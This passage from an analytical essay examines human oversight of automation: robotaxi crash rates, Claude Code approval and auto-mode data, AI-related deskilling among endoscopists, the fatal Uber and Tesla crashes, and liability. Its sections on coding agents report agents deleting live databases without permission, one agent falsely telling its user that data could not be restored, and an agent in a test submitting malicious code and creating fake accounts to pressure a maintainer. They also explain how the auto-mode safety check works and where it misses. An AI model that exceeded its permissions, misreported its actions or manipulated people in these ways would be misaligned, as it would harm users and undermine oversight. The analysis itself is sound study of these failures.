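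None of these records show where drivers were looking. IIHS warns that partial automation can bore drivers and give them a false sense of security, and *Convenience or safety system?* notes that researchers have documented drivers misusing it. Both recommend safeguards in the car to keep drivers attentive. It is plausible that such safeguards help, but researchers cannot test this with insurance claims and police reports. They would need to know when the feature was on, whether the driver was watching the road and how the car responded. Manufacturers are best placed to collect that information but may not want to publish it.

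### Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared about 50 million of these driverless miles with human driving in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding motorways.

| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
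|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| All four, injury crashes only | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Waymo had driven few miles in Austin, so the figures in that row are weak evidence. Across all four cities, its cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was no lower than that of human drivers, but this comparison is based on only three crashes.

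The comparison depends a lot on what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, American regulators required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. But around half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate instead of a third of it.

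Their judgment was subjective, but it doesn't seem to have favoured Waymo. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were only "maybe" serious enough to report.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers on similar roads is harder. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore have driven more on slow streets, where injuries are less likely, but nobody has mileage figures by speed limit. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving.

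Waymo has since published an analysis of more than 270 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026, reporting 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than a human benchmark. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has a stake in these results, but they agree with the independent study. Slower streets and empty seats seem unlikely to account for a difference this large.

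A car with nobody in the driver's seat can be safer than the average human driver. But that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Waymo's cars may still be less safe than a careful driver. Staff can also assist the cars remotely, so they don't operate entirely without human help.

### With and without a safety driver

Companies often test Level 4 cars with a safety driver, who sits in the car and takes over if necessary. Comparing the same cars with and without a safety driver would give direct evidence on whether a human on the loop prevents accidents. Teoh and colleagues counted 89 reportable Waymo crashes, 64 without a safety driver and 25 with one. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so the two crash rates can't be compared.

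The 25 crashes involving Waymo's supervised cars could make safety drivers look harmful or very effective, depending on how far those cars drove. Over 10 million miles, the rate would be 2.5 crashes per million miles, about twice the driverless rate. Over 40 million, it would be about 0.6 per million, half the driverless rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes, but not miles driven or whether anyone was in the driver's seat. Teoh and colleagues ask regulators to require both.

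Comparing crashes per mile in cars with and without safety drivers would not be enough to show whether the drivers prevent accidents. A company has most reason to use safety drivers when its software is new or the city is unfamiliar, and to remove them when it expects few crashes. Supervised cars could therefore crash more often even if their drivers prevented many accidents. A fairer test would run the same software on the same streets and randomly assign safety drivers to some of the cars.

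Tesla's record is much harder to interpret. The company launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, 2025, *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis*). A year later, it said that its cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with no "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the rates in the table, human drivers would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes and 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, so an average driver would have a better than even chance of covering it without an injury crash.

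*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026) described eight crashes in the two months since Tesla launched a service with its Cybercab. That count is uninformative without the miles driven and the severity of each crash.

Tesla also sells private owners a Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it says is ten times safer than human drivers. Senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Where people use the system complicates the comparison. City miles rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the total in about a year, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of Tesla's reports.

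Suppose that people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and that the software makes no difference. Drivers who do half their miles in cities would crash 2.5 times per million miles. If only 36 per cent of the miles driven with the software on were in cities, the rate for those miles would be about 2.1, which would make the software look 17 per cent safer. If the city share then rose to 42 per cent, the rate would rise to about 2.3, although the software would be no worse than before.

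Motorhead argues that the system has become less safe because crashes have increased faster than miles driven. Crashes with airbag deployments rose by 186 per cent off the motorway and by 160 per cent on it. The move to city streets probably explains some of the change in the overall rate, but no one can tell how much unless Tesla publishes crashes and miles for comparable roads. Even then, the figures would measure the software and its driver together, so they could not show how many crashes the driver had prevented or how the software would perform alone.

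### Approvals and rejections in Claude Code

Most records of coding agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of approval prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic thinks many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of commands. The suspicion is reasonable mainly because most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

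The 39 per cent figure for plans is also an ambiguous measure of how much harm people prevent, because a programmer may reject a plan that uses the wrong library or solves the wrong problem. But it does suggest that programmers read plans and have opinions about them. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and arrives when the programmer is already thinking about what to do, whereas a prompt to run one command often interrupts something else.

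About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission prompt, and some of these rules cover any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. For these users, an automated check would often add review where there is now none.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent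 of those under auto mode's automated check. Anthropic found a gap between the two groups at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1 per cent of the manual ones and 3 per cent of the auto mode ones, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. The result reverses whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

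That could happen, for example, if they flag a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, even though the check stopped it. Many harmless auto mode sessions would then enter the sample and lower the 2.4 per cent. If they flag both kinds of session equally often, this problem disappears.

Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those working on live databases may have kept manual approval, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. Their sessions would contain more serious harm because there was more to damage. But other differences could make manual approval look safer. Cautious people may prefer it, and an agent that works longer without interruption has more chances to do harm in each session.

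The grading model might also have wrongly counted a deletion as unrequested harm when the user had knowingly approved it but had not asked for it in words. This could happen only with manual approval.

The comparison is therefore suggestive at best, but Anthropic may be able to make a better one. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default on several plans, while enterprise customers still had to opt in for a time. Anthropic could compare how harm per session changed in the two groups, which would control for many of the lasting differences between their users.

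### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's supervision changes as they use Claude Code more. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By around 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

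In the terms used here, these users seem to move from being in the loop to being on it. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it. The longest turns, roughly one in 1,000, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, which left more time to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. These users still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

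Anthropic describes the growth in automatic approval as a gradual accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusual. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so these people must have averaged about five sessions a day or more. Programmers who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

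The study also cannot show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. People interrupt when they notice a mistake, but also when they change their minds or want to add a detail. An experienced programmer who interrupts at the right moment could be a better overseer than a beginner who approves everything, but only as long as the programmer can still tell when something is going wrong.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

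Some evidence on whether people lose that ability comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software once they were used to it.

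After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the equipment switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

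On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was better than on days without it but no better than before the doctors started using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it.

There are other possible explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled in the second period, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. The paper attributes the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may therefore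 have changed too. It is somewhat reassuring that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same, because these are the more dangerous ones.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. A hospital may be able to correct a careless habit by checking results and giving doctors an incentive to improve them, but restoring a lost skill takes practice.

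Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which proposes a more favourable interpretation called skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about the growths. This becomes unsafe if the AI fails and nobody has kept up the skill of spotting growths unaided. They recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular work with it switched off.

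Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are more worried. Their letter cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors looked around the image less when they had AI, and suggests that doctors may be waiting for the software's marks instead of searching. The software does not warn them about parts of the bowel they have not exposed. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials are now needed to test whether the effect is real.

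A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first and last phases.

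Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a change in habits better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian trial did not randomise the order of its phases, and some inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest effect.

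Even a temporary effect would matter to a hospital. If the software fails one morning, the doctors working that day are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and they may miss more than they would have before the hospital bought it.

### Should an automated check replace approval prompts?

Anthropic and some security specialists want to stop asking people to approve every action of a coding agent. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports similar advice for companies that will soon run thousands of agents. Under Anthropic's approach, software checks individual actions, and people focus on plans and high-stakes changes. The argument is that frequent prompts use up attention without adding much protection and annoy people into turning protection off.

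Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the agent's actions are checked. The agent can freely read files and edit those in the current project. A quick filter screens riskier actions and usually blocks uncertain ones, and a slower model then reviews whatever the filter flagged. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence whether an action is approved. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. The system brings the user back in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

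In tests, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. The test also included only cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

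In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. The user could say in a second whether it does. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

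Critics fear that people who no longer make the small decisions will become unable to make the large ones. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies to AI much the same argument Bainbridge made, that skills fade without use. It recommends regular work without AI and proof that overseers can override it, but doesn't oppose using AI. The endoscopy studies give the critics' concern some support but don't establish it. Some users do still pay attention. *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes Anthropic's usage data as more nuanced than the idea that nobody reviews anything.

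Reviewing plans can also miss dangers in practice, because the danger is often in a detail that the plan leaves out. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mistake. Reviewing the plan probably would not have, because a person could sensibly approve a plan to "set up billing access" and never learn about the role.

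The automated check is very likely an improvement for people who approve prompts without reading them or have already turned them off. The case for it is much weaker where people read the prompts and have information that the check lacks. Deployers can still keep human approval for irreversible actions, but they would have to list those actions in advance, because a user who sees only plans may not notice when such an action is about to happen.

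## Accident investigations: what the human in the loop did

Crash and usage data rarely show what an overseer was looking at or how long they had to act. Investigators can often find this out for a single accident by combining video, system logs and phone records. Their findings also help identify who could have prevented the harm with the least expense or effort, and that is often the best party to give an incentive.

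### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, which drove by itself on routes Uber had mapped. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. Uber both manufactured and deployed the driving system.

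The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The table uses the timeline from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
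|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
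| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement towards the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

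Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that the car would brake violently at false alarms. Whenever avoiding a collision seemed to need hard braking, the software waited so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. But the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the system's maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

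Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact could probably have greatly reduced the harm, even after the software's long failure to predict Herzberg's path. The car was then about 73 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. In police tests, it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. By a rough calculation, if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to act, the car would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39.

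The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

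Volvo had a stake in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The feature was designed to protect pedestrians only up to 43 mph, about the car's speed at that moment. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

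### What the safety driver could have done

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, she had put her personal phone there, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed this, saying she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. On either account, she wasn't watching the road for about five of the last six seconds.

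The operator could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car along the road under the same lighting and could see a person in dark clothing from 637 feet away. An attentive driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was coming out of a bend, but could have seen her for the last 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

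*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. An attentive driver would not have had to respond instantly, but the harder demand was to be attentive at the right moment on a loop that Vasquez had already completed 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring by someone who has come to rely on a machine.

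Complacency doesn't fully explain what happened, though. Unlike some lapses of attention, putting on a television show is a choice, so incentives should be able to reduce this kind of carelessness.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted Vasquez that the system was about to disengage, and she took manual control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency. In Volvo's simulation, however, the collision warning would have sounded only 2.5 seconds before impact. A warning might have saved Herzberg, but automatic braking would have been a much more reliable safeguard.

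### How Uber supervised its drivers

Uber's safety drivers already had strong reasons not to use their phones. Company policy banned phone use in the car, and drivers could be fired for it. Arizona law also forbids drivers from watching video. A crash could kill someone and send the driver to prison.

But these penalties were unlikely to affect a driver who did not expect to get caught or to crash. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. If managers checked one shift in 1,000, for example, a driver could watch television on 100 shifts and have about a 90 per cent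 chance of never getting caught.

Uber also gave drivers performance rewards based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and Vasquez received one for the last quarter of 2017. None of these criteria directly measured whether a driver was watching the road, although Uber had video it could have used to check.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, while the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who made notes on a tablet. This let the company put more test cars on the road. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two people. The NTSB points out that a second person could have spotted a hazard and served as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

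Vasquez could have prevented the death by looking up a few seconds earlier, which would have taken almost no effort. But Uber needed drivers to watch the road throughout every shift, and it could not ensure that by relying on them to resist boredom. The cheapest improvement was probably to review samples of the video Uber already had. A second person in each car would have cost more, and keeping Volvo's emergency braking would have required engineering work.

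Uber did that work before it resumed testing nine months later. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo to decide which system took priority in an emergency. It also removed the one-second delay and programmed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

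Uber changed the overseer's job too. It put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gave drivers more time to react.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

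Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber criminally. Vasquez's lawyer argued that the company should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, according to NHPR.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had working controls, a clear view and enough time to act. But Uber controlled almost everything that made her failure likely and made it fatal. Her punishment might make other safety drivers more careful, but it would do little to make a company review its videos or restore a second driver.

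### The Tesla in Katy

In Tempe, the car held back from braking so that a person could take over, but the person was not ready. A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 had almost the opposite problem. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and went through the wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila.

The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the Level 2 system that some news reports on the crash call Autopilot. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn. Instead, it went straight on and crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

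According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the accelerator went to the floor and the car reached 73 mph within six seconds. According to the same documents, the driver did not press the brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that Tesla says he kept the accelerator down until the collision.

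It is less clear why the driver floored the accelerator. He was delivering food, and told investigators that he remembered using the system on a highway and then "passed out". Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Investigators found that he had searched for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". These searches suggest that he wanted the car to drive more assertively, but they are weak evidence that he would floor the accelerator towards a house. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings.

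What could have prevented the crash depends on its cause. If the driver was impatient, he could have prevented it by lifting his foot, and a threat of punishment might have influenced him. If he mistook the accelerator for the brake, he was already trying to brake. If he was unconscious, no incentive could have affected him during those six seconds, though incentives might discourage people from driving when they feel ill. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, an unconscious driver whose foot is on the accelerator has causal power without self-control.

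Media coverage of the findings has focused on whether the software was at fault. Condon (2026) writes in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* that the findings suggest it was not. That may be true of how the software steered and set the car's speed before the driver pressed the accelerator. But Tesla also designed how the car responds when a driver presses the accelerator while the system is on, and that design mattered whether or not the software made a driving error.

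A person on the loop needs some way to overrule the machine, but the system can treat some interventions differently from others. Needless braking on a quiet residential street usually does little harm, while flooring the accelerator towards a junction could easily kill someone. A manufacturer could therefore let the brake take effect at once but limit how far the accelerator can raise the speed when a turn or a building is ahead. A car at 73 mph has about six times the kinetic energy of one at 30 mph, so even a crude limit could make a crash much less deadly.

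Such a limit could also cause accidents, because a driver might need to accelerate out of another vehicle's way, or the software might mistake an open road for a wall. The manufacturer would have to test how often each happens. Still, it can add a limit to every car with a software update, while nobody can prevent every driver from fainting or pressing the wrong pedal.

Avila's daughter and son-in-law have sued both Tesla and the driver. According to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026), their suit relies on the same argument as an earlier Florida case that ended in a $243 million verdict.

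### Agents that deleted databases

Drivers at least have a brake pedal, but people who use software agents may think they have a similar control when they have only given the agent an instruction.

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without permission. It deleted a live database anyway, which included records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function himself and recovered the data.

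Lemkin's instruction was the only approval step that should have stopped the deletion, and the software did not enforce it. No approval prompt appeared, so he had no chance to intervene, however careful he was. He could have kept a separate copy of the data or used a test database, but Replit was better placed to prevent the accident because it could protect all its customers at once.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. It would also improve the restore process and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it limits the damage even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching.

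A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company was using the coding agent Cursor with a Claude model from Anthropic. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume, hosted by another company, Railway, held PocketOS's live database and its backups.

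Crane had not approved the deletion, and Railway's interface carried it out without requiring confirmation. A person watching the agent would have had nine seconds to notice the command, understand that the key gave access to live data and stop the agent. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface to delay such deletions.

PocketOS could have reduced the risk by storing backups elsewhere and using a key with narrower powers. But Railway's change took little work and helps other customers who make the same mistakes. It also makes human oversight more useful, because someone who has a day to notice a deletion doesn't need to watch the agent continuously. A confirmation prompt would have given someone a chance to refuse the deletion, but the experiment with planted commands suggests that many people would have approved it.

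### A reviewer who refused malicious code

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The project's human reviewer rejected the code, and the Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

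The reviewer had several advantages over Lemkin and Crane. The code could not enter the project until someone accepted it, so the reviewer was in the loop and did not have to notice and stop an action already under way. The reviewer was also responsible for the project and did not need the agent to finish its task. A programmer answering an approval prompt usually wants the agent to carry on, and so is tempted to say yes.

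This case shows that a person can stop a capable agent that is trying to get harmful code accepted, at least when refusing is easy and doing nothing is safe. Because it is only one case, we can't tell from it how often reviewers would refuse similar code.

### What case reports cannot show

Accident reports, like insurers' records, leave out the accidents that overseers prevent. The US car-safety regulator has opened 46 special investigations in the past decade involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology, according to Condon, and all of them concern crashes.

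Suppose a system creates 1,000 dangerous situations that will each cause an accident unless its overseer steps in. A good overseer might prevent 990 of these accidents and a poor one only 100. Investigators would then see 10 accidents with the good overseer and 900 with the poor one, but in every accident they examined, the overseer would have failed. If they studied only a few accidents from each case, they could easily conclude that both overseers were useless.

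Uber's test programme had the same problem. By the time of the crash, its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Nobody outside the company can tell how often the drivers stepped in to protect them. One earlier Uber incident is on record because the driver hit a parked car while taking control to avoid an oncoming vehicle, which may have prevented a serious crash.

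Case reports also don't show how much each cause mattered. The NTSB had good evidence that Uber removed a safeguard when it removed the second person, but nobody can know whether that person would have been looking at the road or typing a note when Herzberg crossed. Investigators know where the danger was, which can make it seem more obvious than it was to someone who had seen thousands of harmless crossings. The sight tests and the video make this hindsight less of a concern in the Tempe case.

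Companies could record more of the accidents that people prevent. Uber's tablet already asked drivers to press "Critical" after they took over because of a possible hazard. A company could replay each of these events in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the driver, as Uber and Volvo did to estimate the effects of changes to the car's software and braking. The results would depend on how well the simulator predicts what other people would have done, and a company might prefer not to publish how often its drivers had to prevent a crash. But even a rough count of prevented crashes would show how often the driver made a difference, which no investigation of a fatal crash can show.

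## Who is blamed and who pays: surveys, mock juries, verdicts and sanctions

Prosecutors charged the safety driver in the Tempe crash but not Uber. Other safety drivers who know this have a reason to watch the road, but their employers have less reason to make that easier. Liability and punishment influence people mainly through the consequences they expect, so it matters whom the public, juries and judges blame after an accident. It also matters who pays, which may not be the person or company they blame.

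### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't absorb the impact. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it.

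One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made a serious error, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand.

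Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier studied the history of autopilot and cruise control in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a white paper for the research institute Data & Society. They found that the law continued to focus on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), for example, an army plane on autopilot collided with a light aircraft. The court held that the people in charge of a plane under "robot control" must still keep a constant lookout. The defendant was the government, which operated the plane, rather than the autopilot's maker. Autopilot makers were rarely held responsible for such accidents, which were usually blamed on pilots and airlines.

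Elish and Hwang therefore doubted that driverless cars would cause a legal crisis. They thought courts would probably find a human to hold responsible, as before. They wanted the debate about liability to focus more on designers and engineers, who know much more about a system than its buyers do.

Flying became very safe under these rules, but blaming the operator may work less well for cars. An airline that has to pay for a crash employs engineers who can judge an autopilot, and it can demand a better one. It also trains its pilots and sets their hours. A motorist can do almost none of this, so making motorists pay puts much less pressure on the manufacturer.

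### How people divide blame between driver and car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the primary one, and either driver could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, the primary driver was driving correctly until the secondary driver wrongly stepped in. In others, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it.

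When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine, but they blamed the machine less when both made mistakes. In Tempe, too, both the software and the safety driver failed. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may react too weakly to faulty software, so juries may be a poor way to set safety standards for cars with shared control.

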